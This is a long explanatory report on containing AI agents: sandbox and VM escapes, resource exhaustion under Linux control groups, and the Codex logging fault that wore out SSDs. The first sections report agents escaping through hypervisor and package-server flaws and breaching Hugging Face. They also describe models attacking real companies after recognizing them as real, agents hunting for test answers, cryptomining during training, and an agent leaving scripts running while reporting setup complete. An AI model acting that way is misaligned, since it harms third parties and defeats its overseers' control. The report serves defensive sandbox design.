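Trail of Bits, a security company, tested the hypervisor boundary in August 2026. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes asking an agent to break out of a virtual machine on his development computer. The agent ran GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model to which the company had preview access. The computer ran Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates, with the widely used virtualization software QEMU and KVM. The agent's own program started on the host, outside the virtual machine. The agent could log in to the virtual machine and do anything there. To succeed, it had to escape and read a flag file.

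Dinaburg claims three escapes. About an hour into the first attempt, the host hard locked, meaning the whole machine stopped responding and needed a physical reset. The agent had found that the host's kernel had a flaw made public a few weeks earlier. No ready-made attack was available, so the agent wrote one, which misfired. Dinaburg observed only a crash, but he counts it as an escape because he has no doubt that a revised version of the attack would have worked.

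Dinaburg then installed the newest kernel that Debian 12 offered, but the agent escaped through a library he had not known existed, which gives the virtual machine its network connection. Debian's copy lacked fixes that the library's developers had already made, one of which they had never labeled as a security fix.

For the third round, Dinaburg built a minimal version of QEMU from the latest source code. The agent escaped after about 12 hours by using several previously unknown flaws and a kernel flaw whose fix had not reached Debian. It abandoned a number of other approaches along the way. AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts individual programs, stopped an attack on the host's printing service. The agent also tried to read the host's memory through known weaknesses in the processor, but this was too unreliable, even though Dinaburg runs the computer with the kernel's protections against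 them switched off.

Dinaburg gave the agent little guidance. He says his main job was physically rebooting the machine when its kernel locked up. In another run, against a Firecracker microVM, the agent did not escape, but it hard locked the host again.

The second and third rounds are good evidence that a capable agent can use flaws in ordinary virtualization software to escape. The second is more worrying for most users, because the computer had the updates its Linux distribution provided and many people would have considered it safe.

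The evidence is weaker for an agent that starts inside the virtual machine. An agent on the host may have been able to look up the kernel version, installed packages and security settings, which a confined agent would have to work out. It is hard to say how much this helped. When Marchand and colleagues told models which weakness a scenario contained, Opus 4.5 succeeded roughly twice as often on hard scenarios, while GPT-5 improved very little once it had a reasonable budget.

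Starting the agent on the host also protected it from its own mistakes. Dinaburg chose this arrangement because he expected the attacks to crash the virtual machine, which the agent's program could survive. When the host itself locked up, he restarted it and the work continued. In SandboxEscapeBench, by contrast, a crash ended the attempt. An unconfined agent could also cheat, but Dinaburg accepted that risk because he could audit the final attack.

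The test shows that such escapes are possible. It used one computer and one model, with no count of failed runs, so it does not show how often escapes would succeed elsewhere. It also does not show whether an agent with an ordinary task would attempt one. The Firecracker run is even weaker evidence, because one failed attempt cannot show that a boundary is secure. It does suggest that a boundary can protect the host's data but fail to keep the host running.

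### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The clearest example of agents escaping through an allowed service is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

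The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal server running Artifactory. From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet.

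The next day, two agents separately gained administrator access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out only by going through the package server. Isolating the agent's memory and processor more strongly would not have closed that route, because the server had to accept requests from inside the sandbox.

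Once online, the agents looked for answers to the test. They collected login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet, and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes this behavior partly to tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the package server.

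The incident also included an escape of the second class. On 19 July, agents found that the kernel of the machine hosting their container had a recently published flaw. They adapted a public attack to get out of the container, gained administrator rights on the host, and moved from there through the connected systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for failing to act on earlier signs, and the company's own chronology supports the criticism. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package server. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the server to explore the internal network, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. Heavy agent activity made the server unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Within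 about a day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the incident, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. Accounts of the events in May and June and the kernel escape on 19 July therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

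OpenAI has since required microVMs for all workloads in this research environment. It initially blocked all their outbound connections, and it removed the package server. It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's incidents belong to the first class. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude reached the internet and broke into the systems of a total of three real organizations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open. Claude was told in its instructions that it had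 no internet access and that everything around it was a simulation.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

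Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune, described the models as having broken out of an isolated environment. Anthropic objects to the comparison with OpenAI's case because its models used an open path and none deliberately tried to escape. However, a model can escape without intending to, because whether it has escaped depends on the access it gained. The difference between the cases matters more for prevention. Checking the network connection before the tests would probably have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents, while OpenAI would have needed to find an unknown flaw in another company's product.

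Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This judgment favors the company, and its own account gives some reason to doubt it. The open connection explains how the models got out but only partly explains what they did afterwards. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the system was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

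The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed them until the review in late July. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not detected them either. The six runs are also little help in estimating how often a connection was open, because the count includes only runs that ended in a break-in.

### Whether ordinary virtual machines still suffice

Dinaburg concludes that people can no longer assume that a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. The security specialist Schneier (2026) endorses this conclusion in a blog post, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, and quotes the reasoning behind it. An ordinary virtual machine exposes too much of the host's software to attack, and even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display exposes more. An agent that can study this software for hours may find a usable flaw before anyone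 has fixed it.

InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) accepts that traditional virtual machines are inadequate for such agents, but treats the test mainly as a reason for better maintenance, faster patching and smaller virtualization software. This leads to a less pessimistic view, in which a model can escape only through a particular flaw or mistake, and each one the operator removes leaves fewer to exploit.

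Poor configuration and late patching explain many of the known cases. Anthropic's models had an open connection. The first round of Dinaburg's test and OpenAI's kernel escape of 19 July both relied on published flaws. SandboxEscapeBench can't show how common each cause is, because the researchers chose the mix of weaknesses, but it does show that agents exploit simple mistakes very reliably. For most operators, correcting such mistakes is the cheapest improvement.

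Patching does not prevent every escape, though. Dinaburg's second round succeeded after he installed Debian's latest kernel, and his third used flaws that had no fix. OpenAI had already blocked one set of weaknesses in its package server when agents found another. If an agent can discover new flaws, patching makes an escape take more time and resources, but operators cannot rely on it alone.

How well a virtual machine contains an agent also depends on the agent. None of this evidence shows a well-maintained virtual machine failing against a coding agent that deletes the wrong folder or obeys a planted instruction to copy a password. The escapes that Dinaburg reports came from a model with strong hacking ability that had been explicitly told to break out. But an agent can also attack a system without being told to. In May, one of OpenAI's agents could not download the files it needed to complete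 a spreadsheet, so it tried unsuccessfully to get them by attacking the package server.

Both sides concentrate on the hypervisor, but the hypervisor did not fail in the two cases that harmed other organizations. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a package server, and Anthropic's models used a connection that should have been closed. Replacing every virtual machine with a better one would not by itself close either route. OpenAI's combination of microVMs and a block on outbound traffic addresses both the hypervisor and the network, which makes it a better model for running highly capable agents than either change alone. An ordinary virtual machine is still useful as one layer if the operator can accept losing everything on the host.

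### Effects on the hosts

None of these accounts reports physical damage to a host. The most serious effect on a physical machine was that Dinaburg's computer hard-locked. Kernel attacks often alter the kernel's data in memory, and altering the wrong data can make the kernel stop responding and freeze the machine. A reset normally fixes this because it clears the memory and reloads the kernel from the drive. Dinaburg used the same computer for the later rounds.

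The machines that froze in SandboxEscapeBench were virtual. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew its agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster. Operators take these steps after a break-in because they no longer trust the software, so the steps do not imply that any hardware component had failed. The harm Anthropic describes was stolen credentials, exposed data and unauthorized code on other organizations' systems.

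The agents in these cases also had no reason to send harmful commands to a host's devices. They were trying to read a flag or find the answers to a test, and a broken machine would have made that harder.

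## How a confined agent exhausts the host's resources

An agent that never leaves its sandbox can still bring the host to a stop by overusing the resources it is allowed to use. On Linux, control groups are the main defense. Version 2 arranges them in a tree, where a limit on a parent group constrains every group below it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* defines the settings that matter most for a sandbox.

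| Setting | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| cpu.max | Processor time in each short period | Processes wait for the next period |
| memory.high | Memory, as a soft limit | The kernel slows the processes and tries to free memory |
| memory.max | Memory, as a hard limit | If the kernel can't free enough memory, it kills a process in the group |
| pids.max | Number of processes and threads | Attempts to start another one fail |
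| io.max | Bytes or operations per second on a given drive | Reads and writes wait |

All five default to no limit, so the operator or the container software must set a value to restrict a container's use.

### Processor time and process slots

Coding agents use little processor time on average. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on programming tasks, in containers without resource limits. Average use was 13.2% of one core with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model and 7.6% with GLM-4.7-Flash. The load comes in bursts. A build or test run often starts one worker for every core, and a script with a faulty stopping condition can keep a core busy until someone notices. An agent that hands work to other agents running in parallel, called sub-agents, can start several builds at once.

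The operator sees a sluggish machine with its fans at full speed. Setting cpu.max restores control by capping the group's processor time. With the default period of 100,000 microseconds, an allowance of 200,000 microseconds gives the group the equivalent of two cores. A related setting, cpu.weight, divides processor time in proportion to each group's weight only when groups compete for it, so a group can use capacity that the others don't need.

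Large operators overcommit their machines, promising sandboxes more resources than the hardware has, because most sandboxes do little most of the time. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs sandboxes to train and test agents. About 90% of its sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, and one server can hold 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs.

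When bursts coincide, overcommitment usually slows programs down, which can mislead an agent. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a speed test that requests ten cores and receives six for most of its run. The agent may then conclude that its latest change made the program slower. In a comparison with sandboxes that had reserved resources, overcommitted sandboxes had higher scores on some benchmarks and lower scores on others. Processor priorities do not completely prevent slowdowns, because two programs can run on the same physical core and compete for its internal parts. DeepSeek added a rule that keeps low-priority work off a core while an urgent task is using it. Together with the priorities, this rule cut the slowdown of urgent tasks from 45.2% to 17.3%.

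Every process and thread needs an identification number, and the kernel has a limited supply. A script that keeps starting copies of itself can use them up within seconds, probably before it fills the memory. An agent can also use them up more slowly if it starts a new test server on each attempt and leaves the old ones running. Once the numbers run out, new commands fail with a message such as "Resource temporarily unavailable". The operator may be unable to open a shell to fix the problem, since a shell is also a process. Setting pids.max keeps this failure inside the sandbox.

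### Memory

Memory is the tighter constraint for most coding agents. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded, the agent program itself needed a steady 185 MB or so, but the tests and installations it started caused bursts of much higher use. In the most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. These bursts lasted one or two seconds, and memory use could change by 2.9 GB within a second, too fast for a person or a slow monitoring program to react.

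Retries also increase memory use. In 28 of the 33 tasks with Haiku and 108 of the 111 with GLM, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and one series reached 56 repeats. Memory from earlier attempts accumulated to as much as 502 MB, so a limit that was high enough for the first attempt could be too low for the fifth. Both models are small, and the tasks averaged about 6 minutes with Haiku and 11 with GLM. A long session with several sub-agents could need much more memory.

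When a group reaches memory.max, the kernel first tries to free memory by dropping cached copies of files and, if the machine has swap space (an area of the drive that holds overflow from memory), moving inactive data there. If this is not enough, the kernel's out-of-memory (OOM) killer ends a process in the group. It kills nothing outside the group in this case. The agent typically sees its command end with the word "Killed".

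The kernel could also kill the agent program, and the work in its current conversation may then be lost. Killing only one process can leave a sandbox half working. For example, a test suite may keep waiting for a database that has been killed. An operator can avoid this with memory.oom.group, which makes the kernel kill all the group's processes together, except any the operator has exempted. Zheng and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own group, so that a limit can stop a runaway test without affecting the agent program. Their evaluation of this design is still preliminary.

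### Eight sandboxes on a 64 GB host

Limits on each sandbox protect the host only if they add up to less than the host can spare. The Linux kernel does not check this. According to its documentation, the limits of child groups can add up to more than their parent has.

Suppose a developer's computer has 64 GB of memory and runs eight sandboxes, each with memory.max set to 12 GB. Together they may use up to 96 GB. The operating system and the developer's own programs use 6 GB. Five agents are building large programs and use 10 GB each, and two are waiting for their models and use 0.2 GB each. The total is 56.4 GB, so 7.6 GB remains.

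The eighth agent now starts a test run with 40 worker processes that need 250 MB each. The total of 10 GB is within the sandbox's limit but more than the host has left. No sandbox has reached 12 GB, so none of the individual limits takes effect. The kernel drops cached files and moves data to swap, if the host has any swap space. The whole machine may become very slow because programs have to wait for data to be read back from the drive. If memory still runs out, the kernel calls the OOM killer for the whole machine, which can kill any process on the host unless the operator has exempted it.

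Linux gives each process a score based on how much memory it uses, adjusted by a value that the operator can set, and kills the process with the highest score. In this example, each test worker is small, but one of the five builds has reached the stage where a single program joins all the compiled parts. That program holds 9 GB, so the kernel kills it. The agent running that build loses it even though the agent's memory use had not changed, while the test run that caused the shortage continues. If the agent restarts the build, the shortage returns. The name of the killed process in the log is therefore weak evidence of what went wrong, and the operator also needs to know which group's memory use was growing.

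To prevent this, the operator can reserve 8 GB for the host and divide the other 56 GB equally, giving each sandbox 7 GB. Alternatively, the operator can keep the 12 GB limits but place all eight sandboxes in a parent group with a 56 GB limit.

| Setting | Most the sandboxes can use | Processes at risk during the test run | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB each | 96 GB | Any on the host | The host itself can fail |
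| 12 GB each, 56 GB in total | 56 GB | Any in the eight sandboxes | One sandbox can still cause a kill in another |
| 7 GB each | 56 GB | Only those in the eighth sandbox | Builds that need 10 GB cannot finish |

If each sandbox gets 7 GB, the test run reaches its own limit and the kernel kills one of its workers. The five large builds would also fail, so the operator might run four sandboxes with 14 GB each instead. The parent group is the better compromise for a personal computer, because it protects the desktop and the operator's shell and keeps the flexibility of the higher limits.

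Strict limits are expensive for companies that run many agents. Zheng and colleagues calculate that reserving enough memory for each agent's peak use would leave over 90% of it unused most of the time. Li and colleagues report that their TideSand system completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as strict reservation. TideSand runs more sandboxes on the same hardware and delays a model's reply when the host lacks the resources to run the command in that reply. The delay looks like a slow model to the agent. The TideSand figures come from the system's developers, but they explain why operators accept the risk of overcommitment.

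Virtual machines can also overcommit the host's memory. A host normally supplies memory as the guest uses it, so eight guests with 12 GB each, a total of 96 GB, can all start on the 64 GB machine. According to Huang and colleagues, a guest does not return the memory its programs release unless someone configures it to report free memory, so its use can stay near its peak long after a burst. If the host's OOM killer selects a virtual machine, the whole guest stops at once, because the host runs it as a single process.

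### Disk space and bandwidth

Disk space usually runs out gradually, because agents often leave behind downloaded packages, container images and logs. The task images in *AgentCgroup* alone took up 456 GB. Space can also run out quickly. An agent on DeepSeek's platform ran a standard command that prints the same text endlessly. The platform saved all output for users to retrieve later, and the saved text grew to tens of gigabytes.

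When a drive is full, programs report "No space left on device". Databases stop, users cannot save their work, and the operating system may be unable to write the log entries that would explain the failure. Control groups have no setting for disk space, so the operator needs to set a storage quota (a file-system rule that caps how much a user or a folder tree may store) or give each sandbox a virtual disk of fixed size. A quota can also cap the number of files. This matters because some file systems can run out of file entries while free space remains, and package installations create thousands of small files. Logs and image caches stored outside the sandbox's disk need limits too.

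Containers can overload a drive that still has plenty of free space. Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers on ten servers and compared copying whole images to each server beforehand with fetching only the files in use. When the servers copied whole images, the peak rate of write operations was nearly twice as high, and the tasks took more than 60 minutes instead of about 35.

The operator sees programs freeze while the processor is mostly idle. A memory shortage can look the same, because the kernel is busy moving data to and from swap. The operator can set io.max to keep one sandbox from monopolizing the drive, but the limit doesn't always cover every write. Programs usually write to memory first, and the kernel copies the data to the drive later. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel can attribute those delayed writes to the sandbox's control group only on certain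 file systems, including ext4, btrfs and XFS. On others, it attributes them to the root control group, which has no limit.

### What containers share in the kernel

Containers share a kernel that quotas cannot completely divide. For example, the kernel uses locks to make processes take turns changing shared data. Thousands of busy containers can spend much of their time waiting for the same locks, even if each stays within its limits. DeepSeek's model report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes dividing the company's servers into separate units, partly to balance heavy memory overcommitment against this waiting.

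Some commands can also crash the shared kernel, and every container with it. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that searched for text in every file on the system, including special files that expose the kernel's internal state. Reading one of them triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent ran attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to a separate target machine, as it should have. A third, looking for hidden answers, tried to get past file restrictions by swapping the contents of two files. This corrupted the file system's records and forced it to shut down.

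The first two agents were not trying to damage anything. None of the three cases involved using too much of a resource, so lower limits would not have helped. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so a crash of this kind should stop only the containers in that virtual machine and leave the physical server running. The company can also keep different users' sandboxes on separate servers, though each server then holds fewer sandboxes.

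### Graphics processors and the ROME incident

A graphics processor, or GPU, has its own memory and divides its own time among jobs, and the settings in the first table cover neither. When sandboxes share a GPU, one job can fill the GPU's memory and make the others fail with out-of-memory errors, even when the host has plenty of main memory free. An agent can cause this by starting a second training run before the first has ended.

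The simplest limit is to give a sandbox no GPU, or one that nobody else is using. Some Nvidia GPUs also have a feature called Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one GPU into isolated parts. DeepSeek uses it when agents measure the speed of GPU programs, and lets lighter jobs share a GPU without dividing it.

Partitioning does not stop an agent from misusing the capacity it already has. *Let It Flow* (2025), the research paper on Alibaba's ROME model, reports such a case during reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks repeatedly and strengthens the actions that score well. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

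The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts returned at irregular intervals over several runs. They then compared the alert times with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the commands that led to it. The agent had used GPUs assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one instance had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have given that computer access to the server. Nobody had asked the agent to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

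The matching records are good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic, but they do not show why it mined. The researchers describe the behavior as a side effect of training, which is an interpretation. They list diverted computing capacity, higher costs, and legal and reputational risk as harms, but do not say how much GPU time they lost or report damage to any GPU.

The firewall raised the alarm, but a high GPU load would not have looked unusual, because training and mining both keep a GPU busy. Blocking outbound connections and sending an alert when unexpected programs ran on the GPU would probably have been more useful here than any quota.

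### The OpenClaw study and "destroyed servers"

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied interacting agents. The study has become associated with the phrase "destroyed servers", but the harm it documents is much less physical than that phrase suggests. The agents were set up with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat, email, stored memory and a command shell. Each agent ran in a rented virtual machine with 20 GB of storage. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

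In one test, a researcher who did not own the agents asked two of them to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. This is a small amount of computing, far below the limit for a single attempt in SandboxEscapeBench. The processes the agents left behind were a more serious problem. When asked to watch a file for changes, one agent started two background scripts that would run forever, said the set-up was complete and moved on. Scripts like these slowly use up processor time and process slots, and their owner may not know they exist.

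In another test, a researcher sent emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. After ten emails, the agent's owner confirmed that the email server had stopped working. The attachments totaled about 100 MB, or 0.5% of an agent's storage, so they probably exceeded a limit in the mail system rather than filling the agent's disk. In a separate incident, an agent disabled its own email client to try to protect a secret.

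These are losses of service. Shapira and colleagues list destructive system-level actions, denial of service and uncontrolled resource consumption among the behaviors they observed, but not hardware failure. The word "server" can be confusing because in the study it can mean an email service, a virtual machine or a group on the chat platform Discord. If an agent had ruined its virtual machine, the owner could have created another one on the same physical hardware.

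### Heat, and where thermal protection ends

Heavy load heats a chip but rarely destroys it on its own. Processors and GPUs contain temperature sensors. Near a set limit, often around 100°C for a processor, the chip reduces its heat output by lowering its clock speed and voltage, which is called thermal throttling. If the temperature keeps rising, perhaps because a fan has failed, a hardware safeguard cuts the power at a higher threshold. This safeguard works even if the kernel has frozen. Many solid-state drives also slow down when they get hot.

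The operator therefore sees tests that take longer than usual or, less often, a computer that switches off without a final log entry and starts again once it has cooled. Throttling also reduces the work a sandbox can complete within its CPU quota, because the kernel measures cpu.max in time, regardless of clock speed.

This protection is designed to prevent rapid damage from overheating. It does not save open files when the power cuts out, and not every component has its own sensor. Months of running near the limit can age parts faster than light use would, and a hot laptop's battery loses capacity sooner. A drive can wear out even while cool, because its cells tolerate a limited number of writes. On some machines, a process with administrator rights can change fan speeds, voltages or power limits, which can weaken the protection. The agent's heavy load can also expose a part that was already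 failing, such as a power supply that cuts out only when the processor and GPU both draw full power.

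## How background writes wear out a drive

A solid-state drive stores data in flash memory, where each cell holds an electric charge behind a thin layer of insulation. To erase and rewrite a cell, the drive uses high voltage to force charge through the insulation, which damages the insulation slightly. After many cycles, the cell holds its charge less reliably and the drive starts to misread it. The drive can correct a limited number of these errors using extra check data. When a group of cells produces too many errors, the firmware retires the group and uses a spare. Reading causes very little wear, so an agent that searches a large project all day wears the drive far less than one that keeps rebuilding the project.

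The firmware also spreads writes across all the cells, a technique called wear leveling. A program that rewrites one small file thousands of times therefore ages the whole drive slightly instead of wearing out a single spot. Wear depends more on the total volume of writes than on which file receives them.

### Write amplification

A drive writes flash in pages but can erase it only in blocks, which contain many pages. *The 640 TB Silent Killer* (Vaughan, 2026) gives typical sizes of 4 to 16 KB for a page and 256 KB to 4 MB for a block. The firmware can't overwrite a used page, so it writes changed data to an empty page and marks the old one as obsolete. When empty pages run short, it copies the pages still in use from one block to another and erases the first block.

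Because of this copying, the flash receives more data than the host sent. Write amplification is the amount of data written to flash divided by the amount the host sent. Suppose a block has 256 pages, and 192 of them are still in use when the firmware reclaims it. The firmware copies those 192 pages and gains room for 64 pages of new data. Storing 64 pages from the host therefore takes 256 page writes, a write amplification of 4. If only 64 pages were still in use, it would be 256/192, or about 1.3.

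If a share *u* of each reclaimed block is still in use, the write amplification is 1/(1 − *u*). A nearly full drive wears faster because its firmware can rarely find a block that is mostly obsolete. Vaughan puts the common range at 2 to 10, depending on the drive and the pattern of writes.

### What a TBW rating promises

A TBW rating counts the data the host sends, and the manufacturer allows for some write amplification when setting it. Classmethod's *Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs?* (2026) gives about 600 TBW for the 1 TB version of Samsung's 990 PRO, a common consumer drive. That is enough to fill the drive about 600 times. The warranty usually ends when the drive reaches its rating or after a fixed period, often five years, whichever comes first. Spread over five years, 600 TB is about 329 GB a day, far more than most people write.

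An individual drive may last much longer than its rating or fail much sooner. *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs* (2026) says that many drives keep working well past several times their rated volume, although it cites no test. A drive can fail early because of a fault in its controller chip or power circuits, which may be unrelated to how much data it has written.

### The Codex logging fault

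In 2026, users found that OpenAI's Codex was writing to their drives continuously. Codex kept a diagnostic log in a local database using SQLite, a small database engine that stores a whole database in one main file. Developers normally turn on TRACE, the most detailed level of logging, only while looking for a bug, but Codex used it by default. According to Vaughan, the log included raw network messages and a record of files being opened. RUST_LOG, the usual logging setting for programs written in Rust, had no effect on the database.

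TRACE records made up 70.7% of the bytes in the log that Vaughan describes, and copies of telemetry events another 25.3%. Vaughan concludes that about 96% of the volume had no practical diagnostic value for users. These shares come from a single snapshot of the database, so they are only a rough guide to everything Codex had written and deleted before then.

Codex deleted old rows as it added new ones. In one 15-second sample, it inserted 36,211 rows, while the database kept about 680,000 in total. At that rate, Codex would replace the entire log in under five minutes.

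SQLite could also write the same data twice, first to a write-ahead log, which is a separate file of recent changes, and later to the main database. This duplication happens before the data reaches the drive, so it is separate from the write amplification inside the drive and is already included in the drive's own count of incoming data.

The main file stayed about the same size because SQLite reuses the space left by deleted rows, so tools that report file sizes or free space showed nothing unusual. *Codex Desktop continuously generates Crashpad pending dumps, growing without any limit* (Jolg42) reports a much more visible Codex problem, a folder of crash files that had grown to 4.9 GB in one day. At that rate, the folder could eventually fill a drive but would add less than 2 TB of writes a year. The logging fault could write several hundred times as much per day without filling the drive.

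The log grew large for some users. In *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that the log repeatedly filled their disk. Another user shrank the database from 27 GB to 73 MB by compacting it. One likely reason it had grown so large is that SQLite does not normally return freed space to the file system until someone compacts the database. The write-ahead log can also grow if SQLite cannot finish copying its contents into the main file. The forum user worked around the problem with a script that cleaned up the write-ahead log and stopped the Codex processes holding it open.

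### From the first reports to the fixes

A user had reported the problem on 10 April on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's source code. That report, issue 17320, gave sustained write rates of 5 to 16 MiB per second and included a trace of the program's write calls. The report that drew wide attention was issue 28224, *Codex SQLite feedback logs can write ~640 TB/year*. Rui Fan, a developer on the Apache Flink data-processing project, opened it on 14 June under the name 1996fanrui. It described continuous writing to the log database and its write-ahead log. The 1 TB main drive had taken in about 37 TB during 21 days of uptime.

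The article on users' SSDs argues that people dismissed the April report because they judged it by file size, which is plausible but a guess. The June report also differed in giving a yearly total that readers could compare with a drive's warranty, and it reached the front page of the forum Hacker News on 22 June. OpenAI merged its first fix that day, about ten weeks after the April report.

OpenAI merged three changes on 22 and 23 June. One stopped Codex from logging every event on its network connection to the model, and another filtered out the noisiest sources of records. Both came out in version 0.142.0. The third, which stopped Codex from saving log events copied from another logging system, was due in version 0.143.0. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0* (2026) dates that version's stable release to 8 July.

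The commonly quoted 85% reduction is an estimate. Classmethod calls it an expected reduction. The article on users' SSDs attributes the figure to the reporter's feedback on version 0.142.0, while Vaughan credits the reduction to all three fixes together.

OpenAI has addressed the main sources of the writes, but the fixes may not have reached every version of Codex. According to an issue opened on 23 June, the Windows desktop package still had the fault. 0dev's *OpenAI Codex Desktop App Causes Persistent System Lag and SSD Wear*, an unsigned page from July, says that Mac users were still reporting excessive writes. This is weak evidence, but it gives users a reason to check their drives after updating.

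### What 37 TB in 21 days implies

Writing 37 TB in 21 days averages about 1.76 TB a day. Over a year that would be about 643 TB, which the issue's title rounds to 640. At that rate, a drive rated for 600 TBW would reach that limit in about 341 days. The table also covers a person who runs Codex for eight hours a day, assuming that writes fall in proportion, and an 85% reduction in writes.

| Use of Codex | Writes per day | Writes per year | Time to reach 600 TBW |
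|---|---|---|---|
| All day, before the fixes | 1.76 TB | 643 TB | 341 days |
| Eight hours a day, before the fixes | 0.59 TB | 214 TB | 2.8 years |
| All day, with 85% less writing | 0.26 TB | 96 TB | 6.2 years |
| Eight hours a day, with 85% less writing | 0.09 TB | 32 TB | 18.7 years |

All of these figures extrapolate from three weeks on one user's drive. The 37 TB also includes whatever other programs wrote to the drive. Tutorial of Life (2026), a blog, says that checks of individual processes and files identified the Codex log as the dominant continuous writer. Codex is therefore the likely cause of most of the volume, but the checks do not establish its exact share. If other programs wrote a substantial part, cutting logging by 85% would extend the drive's life by less than the table suggests.

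Other machines may have had much less wear. The 37 TB averages 20.4 MB per second, more than the highest rate in the April report. At that report's lower rate of 5 MiB per second, a drive would receive about 165 TB of writes a year and reach 600 TBW in 3.6 years. Vaughan suggested that users estimate their own writes by multiplying 1.7 TB a day by the share of the day that Codex runs, but this could overstate the total by a factor of four.

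Vaughan also estimates that 640 TB of host writes could mean several petabytes written to the flash. This assumes a write amplification near the top of the usual range, which Vaughan did not measure. Frequent small writes can raise write amplification, but log rows that become obsolete within minutes may lower it by leaving blocks with little data to copy.

The evidence supports the claim that the Codex fault could use up an SSD's rated endurance much faster than normal. This is narrower than the claim by Notebookcheck, a hardware news site, that Codex was "quietly destroying SSDs". According to the article on users' SSDs, no drive was publicly known to have failed because of the fault as of 23 June. Drives could still fail later because of it, but the cause would be hard to prove without a record of past writes. Wear matters most on computers with storage soldered to the main board, including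 modern MacBooks, because the owner cannot simply replace the drive.

### Where the logger ran

The logger almost certainly ran outside Codex's sandbox, which applies to what the model asks Codex to do, such as running commands. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists logs among the state that Codex keeps in its own folder, by default in the user's home directory. The source-code change *Move sqlite logs to a dedicated database* puts the log database in the part of Codex that manages this state. A user's crash report, *今日发现的codex崩溃bug,根因分析与解决方法*, describes several threads of the main Codex program writing to the database at once.

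This conclusion is inferred from how the program is built, as OpenAI does not appear to have addressed the question directly. It means the writes required neither a sandbox escape nor a harmful choice by the model. Codex produced them as part of its own record-keeping, so a stricter sandbox around commands would not have stopped them. To limit them, an operator would have had to put the whole Codex program in a control group, container or virtual machine. Even then, the data would have reached the host's drive unless the operator had stored it elsewhere or capped the total.

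### Why a bandwidth cap is not enough

A limit such as io.max caps the write speed but not the total amount written. Writing at a steady 10 MB per second adds up to 864 GB a day, or about 315 TB a year, and would reach a 600 TBW rating in 1.9 years. Many solid-state drives can write hundreds or thousands of megabytes per second, so neither this rate nor the 20.4 MB per second on Fan's drive would necessarily make the computer feel slow.

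A write-speed cap low enough to protect the drive would also slow down useful work. To make 600 TB of writes last five years, the whole machine would have to average no more than 3.8 MB per second, and at that speed, unpacking 1 GB of software packages would take more than four minutes. Agents often write in short bursts with long pauses between them, so the cap would slow them down even when their daily total was small.

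### Total-write budgets

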